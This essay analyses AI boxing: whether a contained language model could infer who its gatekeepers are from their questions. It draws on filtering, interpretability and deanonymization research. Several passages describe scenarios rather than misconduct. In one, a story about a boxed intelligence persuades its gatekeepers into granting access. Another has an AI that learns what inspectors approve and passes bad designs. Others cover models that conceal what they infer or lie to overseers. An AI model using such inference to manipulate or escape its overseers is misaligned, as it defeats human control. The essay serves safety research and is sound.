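The maxim is hard to follow if people want answers to real problems, because an AI in a virtual world works on the problems of that world. To find out whether a real bridge will hold, engineers would have to include its steel and its loads in the simulation, which would also give the AI clues about the world outside.

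### A knowledge module that people can remove

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who also discuss virtual worlds, suggest a less drastic arrangement for an oracle. Its designers would keep its knowledge of the outside world in a separate, read-only module, which they could remove when a question didn't require it. The module would be read-only because an oracle that could write to it could leave notes for itself there and get around the reset between questions.

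Removing the module works for technical questions, since the strength of a girder doesn't depend on human behaviour. It fails for social questions, such as how many drivers would pay a toll, because the oracle needs to know how drivers behave. Many practical questions are partly technical and partly social. Whether a bridge deck can carry 40 tonnes is an engineering question, but a good adviser might add that lorry drivers sometimes ignore weight limits.

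Today's language models have no such module. Training spreads their knowledge of the world across billions of weights, the same weights they use to read the question.

### Three frames of video

Minimising input protects people only if an AI can't learn much from a small amount of it. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that it can. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140, and stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second. Scientists treat the changes as a binary message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about seven weeks to arrive. Its patterns lead them to conclude that it is probably a picture, perhaps of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture, ten years later, shows the objects moving, and a third shows how their motion changes.

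The senders turn out to be slow-witted beings whose computers are simulating humanity's universe. People study the senders' psychology, persuade them to grant internet access, and then build machines in the senders' world. This takes half a billion years for humanity and three days for the senders. Humanity is in the position of the boxed AI, with the senders as its gatekeepers.

Yudkowsky also thinks an ideal reasoner watching webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still rate Newton's theory as more likely. Three is the smallest number of frames that can show acceleration, because two positions give only one speed. He accepts that information theory limits what anyone can infer from a given number of bits, but he thinks the limits are so far above anything people achieve that they are no reason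 to feel safe.

A physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that far too many theories fit the same frames. The apple would look the same if the camera were in a rocket with its engine running, or if floors pulled on things. To arrive at Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that something vastly heavier than the apple lay out of view. Two apples dropped side by side would seem to count against the theory, since they don't visibly drift together. Physicists have measured the attraction between small objects, but only with apparatus shielded from draughts. A longer video or a sharper camera would add data, but little of it would bear on the question. Near the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither theory of gravity.

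A rough calculation supports this. Three uncompressed frames of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, hold about 22 million bits. Suppose the AI uses them to compare a constant downward pull with Newton's, which gets slightly stronger as the apple nears the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories' predictions of the apple's position differ by about 50 nanometres. If the picture shows a scene one metre tall, each pixel covers about two millimetres, or about 40,000 times that difference.

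The evidence that data D provide for hypothesis H₁ over hypothesis H₂, in bits, is

log₂ [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)]

If both hypotheses predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the AI's 22 million bits of data give it practically no evidence about which kind of pull it is looking at.

Some of titotal's readers defended Yudkowsky by pointing out that he claims only that the AI would consider general relativity. Einstein's theory and Newton's predict almost exactly the same fall for an apple, so the frames aren't evidence against Einstein's. An AI familiar with curved geometry might also find the two theories about equally simple. But titotal answers that Einstein built on other discoveries in physics, which three frames don't provide. Even if the AI's list of theories included general relativity, it would also include a vast number of rivals, and the AI would have little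 reason to act on general relativity.

Other readers pointed out that a real photograph records more than motion. The shadows show that the light comes from far above, and drops of water on the apple show how light bends. Somebody also had to make the picture, even if it is computer graphics, and only some of the worlds an AI can imagine contain anyone who would build a camera or draw an apple. For boxing, this matters more than the physics because it concerns what the AI can learn about its makers.

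Titotal has the stronger argument about the physics, but that should give gatekeepers little comfort, because different hypotheses about a writer often predict different words. Suppose 90% of British engineers would write "tonnes" in a question about a bridge, and only 5% of American engineers would. The word is then 18 times as likely to come up if the writer is British, which gives the AI about 4.2 bits of evidence from six letters.

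An AI can use this clue only if it knows roughly how often each group uses the word. If it had never seen human writing, it could learn no more about the writer's country from "tonnes" than it could about gravity from the apple. Keeping the AI ignorant of people would therefore help protect us, if designers could do it.

### Building AI that does not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) ask safety researchers to put more work into AIs that can work without human models. They use "human model" to mean anything an AI learns about how people think or what they want, such as a way to predict which plans people would approve.

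One of Kumar and Garrabrant's reasons for keeping the AI ignorant is that checks on its work are then more reliable. They imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city, and people who inspect the design before it is built. Suppose that 80 of every 100 designs are good and that the inspectors approve all of those. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, they might catch 18 of the 20 bad designs, so 80 of the 82 they approve are good. If it has learned what inspectors like to see, all 20 bad designs might pass, and the inspection would achieve nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that a high mark is no longer good evidence that the student knows it.

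They also worry about manipulation. If an AI understands people well, a small fault in its design is enough for it to start using that understanding against them. The same fault would probably do less harm in an AI that knows only about puzzles.

It is hard to keep an AI from modeling humans. People are much better at showing an AI what they want than at specifying it completely, and an AI that learns from these demonstrations also learns about people. Even abstract tasks contain some information about whoever set them. A library of formal proofs, for instance, shows which theorems people thought worth proving and what they named them.

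If people supervise an AI by inspecting its reasoning and rewarding the parts they approve of, the AI will learn what they approve of. To prevent that, designers would have to give up much of their oversight, which might make the AI more dangerous overall.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Developers have mostly done the opposite, since they build language models by training them on human text.

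### Filtering the training data

Developers can still remove some of that text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this could keep a model from learning facts related to biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged documents that contained at least two. Their strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version used a second program to check some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

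The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. On questions about the filtered subject, they scored no better than chance when they rated each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models further, which is called fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps.

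Another result matters more for boxing. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still use those facts when somebody supplied them. A gatekeeper's query can supply facts in the same way, so an AI that had never read about bridge engineers could learn something about them from a long enough question.

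Later experiments made filtered knowledge harder to recover. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, although 1.8 billion parameters is still small.

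Rathi and Radford filtered tokens because models can learn from fragments. They mention GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained a model on filtered data and, between ordinary training steps, added steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one trained with filtering alone.

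Filtering depends on finding the text to remove among hundreds of millions of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as drawbacks. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative in which developers steer the unwanted knowledge into particular weights during training and then delete those weights. This is fairly close to the removable module that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had in mind. In earlier experiments, similar methods still worked when the developers had identified only half of the harmful examples.

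All of these experiments dealt with subjects that a filter can pick out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Knowledge of people seems even harder to filter. Novels, recipes, product reviews and complaints about software are all full of it, since each shows what somebody wanted and how they asked for it. A filter strict enough to remove all of that would leave hardly any text to train on.

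Filtering is more promising for hiding particular people. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions scrubbing sensitive personal information from all of a new language model's pretraining data. The designers of a box could go further and remove everything written by or about the gatekeepers, along with any description of the box. This would probably help, since Claude was better at identifying anonymous peer reviewers when more of their writing was likely to be in its training data. But the designers would have to choose the gatekeepers before training the AI, and find whatever those people had posted under other names.

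### Reconstructing withheld facts

Removing a fact does little good if an AI can work it out from what remains. Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now far behind the best. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about how far an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", was from well-known cities. They used only cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added some error to the distances.

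No single statement was enough to identify the place. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle. The distance from a second city usually narrows this to two points, and a third distance is enough to tell which is right. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five places, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, or that it was in France, and name a food people eat there. It did so without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

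The models also learned how biased a coin was from the results of individual flips, and learned mathematical functions from pairs of inputs and outputs. They were unreliable, though, and failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than the smaller GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

These tests made the inference fairly easy, since the hints were plentiful and together determined the answer. When developers remove a fact from real training data, the remaining hints may be much rarer. But GPT-4's better performance suggests that more capable models are better at this, and current models are far more capable than either model tested. Developers can search a large dataset for statements of a fact, but they can hardly search for every set of harmless documents that together imply it.

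*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines a related ability of models to use facts from their earlier training to explain new examples. This ability could be why models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable. It might also help an AI recognise that it is in a box. Web text includes descriptions of AI boxing, so an AI trained on it could notice that its own situation matched them.

### What is left for the query to reveal

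A model trained on web text therefore fails Chalmers's condition before anyone asks it a question. It has already learned a great deal about people in general, including how they argue, what tends to persuade them and roughly which people write "tonnes" rather than "tons". Filtering the training text might remove information about a few people or a narrow subject, but the model would still learn about human beings from the rest.

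The model doesn't know who is asking a particular question, from where, or why. General knowledge can make some answers more likely than others, such as an engineering office for a question about bridges, but it can't single out one person. Most of the clues needed for that have to come from the query and its circumstances, and the model has already learned in training how to interpret them.

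## How a language model infers the writer from the wording

Developers train a language model to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next token), usually without telling it who wrote the text. The model learns to infer things about writers anyway, because different people continue the same sentence in different ways.

### Predicting the next word

Suppose a model has read most of a gatekeeper's question: "Will the deck still carry 40 tonnes if we leave out the second". The next word could be "girder", "beam" or something else, and the chances depend on who is writing. If the model doesn't know, its best prediction is an average over the possible writers, weighted by how likely each one is:

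P(next word | text) = Σₐ P(a | text) × P(next word | text, a)

Here a is a possible writer or kind of writer. P(a | text) is the probability that a wrote the text so far, and P(next word | text, a) is the probability that a would continue it with that word.

When the next word arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each writer:

P(a | text, word) = P(a | text) × P(word | text, a) / P(word | text)

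The denominator is the prediction from the first formula, so a writer becomes more likely if they would have used the word more often than predicted, and less likely if they would have used it less often.

In this invented example, only bridge engineers and members of the public ask such questions, and before reading anything the model assigns a 10% probability to the writer being an engineer. Engineers are 4 times as likely as the public to write "deck" where it appears, 1.5 times as likely to write "carry", and 6 times as likely to write "girder" (60% versus 10%). For simplicity, the other words are equally likely from either group.

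| After reading | Odds of engineer to public | Probability of an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| "deck" | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| "carry" | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| "girder" | 36 to 9 | 80% |

Just before the last word, the model assigns a 40% probability to the writer being an engineer, so it gives "girder" a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30. A model that ignored the earlier clues would still assign 10% to an engineer, and would give "girder" only 0.15.

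Training scores each prediction by −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. If the word is "girder", the model that tracked the writer has a loss of 1.7 bits and the other has a loss of 2.7. If it is some other word, the model that tracked the writer has a slightly higher loss. Because "girder" comes next 30% of the time, tracking the writer reduces the average loss for this prediction by about 0.1 bits. Over billions of words of training text, reductions like this push a model towards inferring who is writing, even though nobody has labelled the text by author.

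These formulas describe ideal predictions, and a network might approximate them without representing writers. It could instead learn thousands of small rules, such as making "favour" more likely after "colour". Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it forms anything like a representation of the writer.

### What knowing the author saves

A good predictor can also compress text. If the model gives a word probability p, a suitable code stores that word in about −log₂ p bits, so likely words take up little space. The training loss therefore also measures the size of the compressed text, and anything that improves prediction makes that text smaller.

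Knowing the author improves prediction, and information theory relates the saving to what the text reveals:

H(text) − H(text | author) = I(text; author) = H(author) − H(author | text)

The left side is the average number of bits saved by knowing the author in advance. The right side is how much the text reduces uncertainty about the author. They are equal because mutual information is the same in both directions.

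*Truesight* takes this further and argues that the shortest description of a text "probably routes through a description of its author". That isn't quite right, because describing the author also takes bits. For any author a,

−log₂ P(text) ≤ −log₂ P(a) − log₂ P(text | a)

The right side is the number of bits needed to name the author and then store the text as that author would write it. The left side is the number of bits needed to store the text using the averaged prediction. The left side can't be larger, because P(text) is the sum of P(a) × P(text | a) over all authors, and a sum of positive terms is at least as big as any one of them. A model therefore gets the full benefit of inferring the writer by spreading its probability over many writers and shifting it as it reads. There may be no single moment, for a gatekeeper to detect, when the model settles on who is asking.

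Experiments with novels support the basic argument. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), Stropkay, Chen and colleagues trained small models from scratch, each on about 643,000 tokens of one author's writing. The eight authors included Jane Austen and Mark Twain. The researchers then tested every model on books they had held back. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the model trained on a book's own author always predicted that book best.

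Novels differ in subject as well as style, so Stropkay and colleagues repeated the training with part of the text masked. The models still reliably learned five of the eight authors' patterns from function words alone, such as "the" and "if", and six from the other words alone. When every word was replaced with its part of speech, they learned three. A good deal of the information about an author therefore remains when the subject matter is removed, at least in a whole book.

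The saving per word is usually small. *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation* reports a 2017 experiment in which giving a model six labels for the style and content of each sentence lowered its perplexity from 24.4 to 23.3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average loss in bits, so a model with a perplexity of 24 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. The labels therefore saved log₂(24.4 / 23.3), or about 0.07 of the original 4.6 bits per word.

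*Human Language Modeling* (Soni, Matero and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effect from giving a model a social media user's earlier posts. Perplexity fell from 48.5 to 26.1, or about 0.9 fewer bits per token. But people return to the same topics, and the comparison model was trained on single messages, so much of the gain may come from having more relevant text.

Both results suggest that *Truesight* exaggerates when it says the "strongest predictor of which tokens come next is who is writing". The immediately preceding words usually matter far more. For example, nearly everyone will write a noun after "leave out the second".

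Knowing the author also helps less as a text goes on. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) describes a model that benefited most from knowing the author when it had seen little of the document. By the end of a long document, it could learn most of what the name would have added from the text itself. Longer texts can still improve a model's predictions, though. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the number of bits needed for each new character was still falling after thousands of characters, with no sign of levelling off. Some of that improvement could come from a better idea of the author, and some from the names, plot and subject of the text.

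### How many words it takes

Singling out one person among a million takes about 20 bits of information, and singling out one person among everyone alive takes about 33. Suppose, for illustration, that style reveals 0.1 bits about the writer per word. Then 200 words would be enough to pick the writer out of a million people, and 330 words would be enough to pick them out of everyone alive.

At that rate, the 14 words of the complete girder question would reveal 1.4 bits, which isn't quite enough to tell which of three people wrote it. Fifteen questions of the same length would reveal about 21 bits if the model read them in one conversation.

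This sum makes identification look easier than it is, for several reasons. One is that clues overlap. In the earlier example, "tonnes" was 18 times as likely to come from a British engineer as from an American one. Somebody who writes "tonnes" once will nearly always write it again, so a second and third use add almost nothing. The odds stay close to 18 to 1, rather than rising to 18³, or 5,832 to 1, as they would if each use were an independent clue. As with the content, style and circumstances of a query, each word should count only for what it adds to those before it. Words tend to add less as the text gets longer, so a rate measured on a short text can't be assumed to hold for a longer one.

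People also write differently in different settings. One established way to identify an author is to train a language model on each candidate's writing and choose the candidate whose model has the lowest perplexity on the disputed text. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes a network of this general kind that won the English and Greek parts of a 2015 competition but did badly in Dutch. Its developer blamed the Dutch result on a large difference in genre between the texts of known authorship and the disputed ones. A boxed AI would often face the same difficulty. For example, it might know an engineer's blog posts about cycling but have to recognise her from a two-line question about girders.

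The model can also be wrong about how people write. If American engineers who work abroad usually write "tonnes", but the training data contains little of their writing, the model would mistake them for British engineers. Reading more of their questions might make it more confident in that mistake.

Finally, a model can't name a writer from her wording alone if its training data contains nothing by or about her. It has no way to estimate how she in particular would continue a sentence, so it can only place her in groups that the data covers. Working out that she is one of, say, 50,000 British bridge engineers supplies about 17 of the 33 bits needed to pick one person out of 8 billion, but the model has nothing to compare her style with to get the other 16. That description could still identify her if somebody had pasted a staff list into the same conversation and she was the only British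 engineer on it.

Even when a model is told who the author is, it needs enough of that author's writing to benefit. In *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models* (2019), giving a model a set of numbers for each author generally improved its predictions. But when each author had a separate, unconnected set for each time period, the predictions were usually worse than with no author information, because the model overfitted the few texts behind each set.

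### Evidence from inside the models

As a network processes a text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can check whether these contain information about the writer by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations used to predict the writer's traits. If such a simple formula succeeds, the activations must contain that information in a fairly accessible form.

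Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with a made-up encyclopedia written by three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author and consists of ten statements that the author believes. Andreas trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 such articles, without telling it that there were different types of author.

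After the network had read five statements, a linear probe on its activations identified the type of author 98% of the time. That may be about as good as possible. If sets A and B are equally large and have no statements in common, an author who believes everything will pick all five statements from the same set one time in 16, and will then look just like an author who believes only that set. Since a third of the articles come from authors who believe everything, even a perfect reasoner would be wrong about one time in 48, or 2%.

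The network also used this information. When Andreas set its starting activations to the average for authors who believe A, it produced statements from A 89% of the time.

Real writers don't come in three types, and Andreas says that models only "sometimes" infer partial, approximate versions of what a writer believes and wants. But he also describes a 2017 experiment on real text, in which researchers trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. The researchers could tell from a single number in the network's activations whether a reviewer liked the product, and that number predicted whether film ratings were good or bad with 92% accuracy. By changing it, they could make the network write praise or complaints.

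Later work studied chatbot users instead of reviewers. In 2024, researchers used linear probes to read a chatbot's estimate of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and proposed showing this estimate to users on a dashboard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that when a different user took over, a small model's internal guess at the user's age group usually took about one turn to adjust. If somebody told the model about the switch, the guess adjusted immediately.

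In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for a compact representation of the user in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Using tens of thousands of real conversations and adversarial prompts, they had each model answer multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, such as continent, income and trust in AI, and recorded the probability of every option. They then trained a converter to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model. The second copy had not seen the conversation, so it could match the first copy's answers only by using the 128 numbers.

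Those numbers kept nearly all the information about the user that linear probes could find in the full activations, which were 32 times as long. They also affected the model's answers about the user. In one of the three models, Llama 3.1, editing them to change a particular trait flipped 78% of the answers about that trait, while a random change of the same size flipped 13%. The edits also flipped an average of 37% of the answers about other traits, so the model doesn't represent each trait independently of the others.

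Holmov and colleagues also found a problem with earlier studies, which often trained probes on prompts in which the user announces a trait or gives an obvious hint. In Llama 3.1, probes trained this way scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. Designers who tested a boxed AI by planting statements such as "I'm a nurse" could therefore be misled about how it represents a gatekeeper who has announced nothing.

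On average, each model inferred much the same user, a European man with a middle income, no particular politics, a neutral mood and harmless intentions, although the models were confident only about the intentions. Their pictures of most individual users were fairly close to this average. The average resembles a prior in Bayes' rule, a starting guess that an ordinary conversation shifts only a little. Holmov and colleagues measured what the models inferred about users, and those inferences may be wrong or based on stereotypes.

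A language model's wrong belief about a user can affect its answers. Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using two models. One describes activations in words, and the other reconstructs the activations from that description alone. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that Claude had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it wrote any Russian. The idea appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

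The cause was probably faulty training data. Some examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language. To predict those answers, Claude had to guess the original language from the English question, and it seems to have learned to look for signs of a foreign language everywhere. This fits the argument from prediction, since a model will learn to infer whatever helps it predict its training data, even when that data is faulty.

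The written descriptions also contain many errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often include invented details about the text, such as a king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur over several tokens, so a description that includes "non-native speaker" ten times is more trustworthy than one that mentions the speaker's home town once.

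### Why asking the model is a poor test

A gatekeeper can't reliably find out what a boxed AI has inferred by asking it, because a model can represent something about a user without reporting it. *Truesight* suggests that the model may be too polite to guess aloud. It might also be unable to put the information into words, much as people can recognise a face without being able to describe it, or it might have a reason to lie. The gatekeeper can also ask only about things that come to mind.

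The question used to probe a model's assumptions about a user can also change the answer. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user, hoping the main character would show what the model assumed about the user's gender. The character was almost always female, whoever the user was.

Choi and colleagues had more success with questions that require an assumption about the user without mentioning it. If somebody talks about the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model may give the rate for the euro, which suggests it assumes the user is French. They call this a revealed belief. They also trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations. On real conversations, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time,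 compared with 56% when they asked Llama directly. Both figures are low, but the decoder matched Llama's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at identifying what Llama assumed than what was true. Identifying the assumption is more useful to a gatekeeper who wants to know what the AI believes.

The decoder in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) first reduces the activations to a short list of concepts, such as "explosives", and then answers questions from that list. It too did better than asking the model, on tasks such as detecting secret hints and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

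Reading a model's written reasoning is no substitute for these tools. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told Claude who its user was through an email address and a memory file, then gave it tasks where the user's identity should not matter. Claude's answers shifted slightly for well-known AI researchers, but an automated judge found explicit mentions of recognising the user in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). The judge saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left some mentions out.

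Zhong and colleagues also compared 24 models from several companies. An older model, GLM-4.6, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still shifted with it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The researchers supplied the identity, so the results concern what models leave out of their reasoning, not how well they recognise somebody's style.

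In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* (2025), Gwern proposed a more general measurement that uses sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a model's activations as a very long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given text, so that each number is more likely to have a clear meaning, such as "San Francisco". Researchers would run many texts by one author through the model and keep the numbers that stayed nonzero whatever the topic. Gwern calls the result a persona. The researchers could then force the model to adopt that persona and ask it where it comes from, which might reveal guesses about a user that the model would not otherwise state.

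Researchers could also use the persona to measure the model's knowledge of authors without listing every trait it might have inferred. They would make the model predict one author's text while using another author's persona, and record how much worse its predictions were. Gwern gives 0.01 bits per character as a possible loss. At six characters per word, that is 0.06 bits per word, close to the saving from the six style and content labels in the 2017 experiment. Researchers could then give the model the true author's age, sex and location and see how much of the loss this removed. The remaining loss would be due to subtler clues that nobody had thought to ask about.

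Gwern's page proposes this test but reports no results, and the test would probably overstate how much information about an author improves the model's predictions. Suppose a writer spells "colour" with a u 99% of the time. A model that gives that spelling a 50% chance loses about 1 bit compared with one that has information about the writer. If researchers make the model assume a writer who uses the u only 1% of the time, it loses 6.6 bits, and most of that loss comes from the false assumption. Comparing against an average persona would give a fairer figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders have gaps, so a low figure could mean that the tool missed information the model had.

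## How much models have been shown to infer about writers

Looking inside a model can reveal what it infers about a writer, but not whether the inference is correct. To check that, researchers need texts by people whose traits or identities they already know. Some researchers ask the model for a trait, such as the writer's sex or education. Others ask it to name the writer, with or without a list of candidates.

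A score means little unless we know how well guessing would do. A random guess at a writer's sex is right about half the time, while a random guess at the writer's name from 100,000 candidates is right once in 100,000 tries. Identifying the writer among that many takes about 17 bits of information. The subject of the text also matters, because a model could name the designer of a famous bridge from her account of building it without using anything about her style.

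### Early measurements

In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tried to identify who wrote anonymous posts from among 100,000 blogs. Their program, which didn't use a language model, compared each post's punctuation, frequency of common words and other features of style with samples from every blog. It picked the right blog more than 20% of the time. But the anonymous posts came from the same blogs as the samples, and people write more consistently on one blog than across different settings.

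Language models have already read a great deal of people's writing in training, so they don't need a fresh set of samples to infer things about a writer. In 2023, Staab and colleagues asked models to infer traits such as income and location from Reddit posts. GPT-4's first guess was correct about 85% of the time, and larger models consistently did better than smaller ones. However, human investigators supplied the answers used to score the guesses, so the experiment couldn't show whether models can infer traits that people miss.

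Another early test looked at whether gpt-4-base could name the author of a comment. OpenAI had not trained this version of GPT-4 to chat, so it continues whatever text it receives. Given a 300-word LessWrong comment followed by the words "comment by", it assigned a probability of about 92% to the real author, Gwern. He was easy to identify because he had written more than 11,000 comments on the site. For a comment by Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, the model assigned her name a probability of only 6%.

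Though small, that 6% is about 1,100 times the probability the model gave Barnes's name after someone else's comment on the same post. The post's subject therefore can't explain the difference, which amounts to about 10 bits of evidence. An older model, davinci-002, got about 2 bits from the same pair of comments.

Chat models seemed worse at this. Gwern reports that ChatGPT-4 answered with a list of famous AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton, most of whom write nothing like Gwern. But when someone had GPT-4 complete the attribution, as gpt-4-base had done, it named Gwern ten times out of ten. So the way people ask can hide what a model can infer.

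In 2024, researchers tested GPT-3.5 on people who were not known for their writing. They usually gave the model about 300 words from each of 300 dating profiles from 2012 and asked about five traits.

| Trait | Accuracy from population shares alone | Accuracy of GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education | 56% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or older) | 53% | 66% |
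| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 did worse at guessing sexual orientation than it would have by answering "straight" every time. It guessed age correctly more often than chance, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the population averages.

Dating profiles are unusually revealing, since people write them to describe themselves. When the researchers left out profiles with words that gave away the writer's sex, accuracy on that trait fell by only two percentage points. On newer student essays about set topics, GPT-3.5 still got the sex right 80% of the time. Traits seem harder to infer from ordinary conversations with a chatbot. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 about its users' gender, it was right 56% of the time.

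These scores are not nearly enough to identify anyone. If a trait has two equally common values, guessing it with 86% accuracy provides about 0.4 bits of information. Five such traits would provide about 2 bits, and singling out a stranger takes 33 bits.

### Matching people by the facts they mention

A model that can search the web can identify a writer without having memorized anything about them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of 338 people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had all linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model had removed names, usernames and personal links from the summaries. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between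 $1 and $4.

Lermen and colleagues also tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published. They tried it on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research and judged that it had identified nine of them. They had to check the matches by hand because nobody has a list of the correct identities.

A larger experiment used a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles instead of web search. A language model extracted facts and habits from each Hacker News account, a search program found similar profiles, and a second round of reasoning chose among the best matches. When set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system matched 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an older method. At the same setting, it matched only 2.8% of people across different Reddit communities about films.

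These figures mostly reflect facts about the writers, since the summaries still included employers, universities, interests and the names of people the writer knew. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are also probably less careful about anonymity than most. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab that the models use clues a skilled investigator would notice, and that their main advantage is lower cost. This is somewhat encouraging for boxing, because a careful person could look for the same clues before sending a query. A boxed AI also can't search the web, though giving it a staff directory would put it in a similar position to a model that can.

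### Kelsey Piper's 125 words

In 2023, one blogger needed custom code and an export of posts to unmask people on a small online forum. By 2026, he could just paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask it to guess the writer.

*I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026) describes the best-known test of this kind. The journalist Kelsey Piper keeps unpublished drafts for testing new models. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the author from 125 words of a draft column about political television, while ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026), she had first announced the result on 17 April 2026, based on 1,000-word samples.

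To rule out leaks from her account, Piper turned off Claude's memory, had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and sent the text directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface, but the answer stayed the same.

Piper also tried texts unlike her published work. Claude named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words of a fantasy novel to identify her. The result for the essay is less surprising because the essay describes competitive debating, which Piper had written about elsewhere.

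The columnist Megan McArdle then repeated the test on her own unpublished writing. According to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), Claude needed 1,441 words of one piece to identify her, 1,132 words of a science fiction novel, and as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details. She kept shortening the passages, and the result depended on which passage she chose, so her shortest success makes the task look easier than it would if she had fixed the length in advance.

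### Failures and false leads

Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other people in the channel, one of whom was Piper. Given another friend's messages, it named somebody in the same circle.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills argues that this makes Piper's results less impressive. If a model attributes anything in a certain style to the best-known person who writes that way, it will be right whenever that person tests it on their own writing. Mills has blogged under his own name for more than ten years, yet Claude failed to identify him from a complete published post, even though he had accidentally left in the title of his blog.

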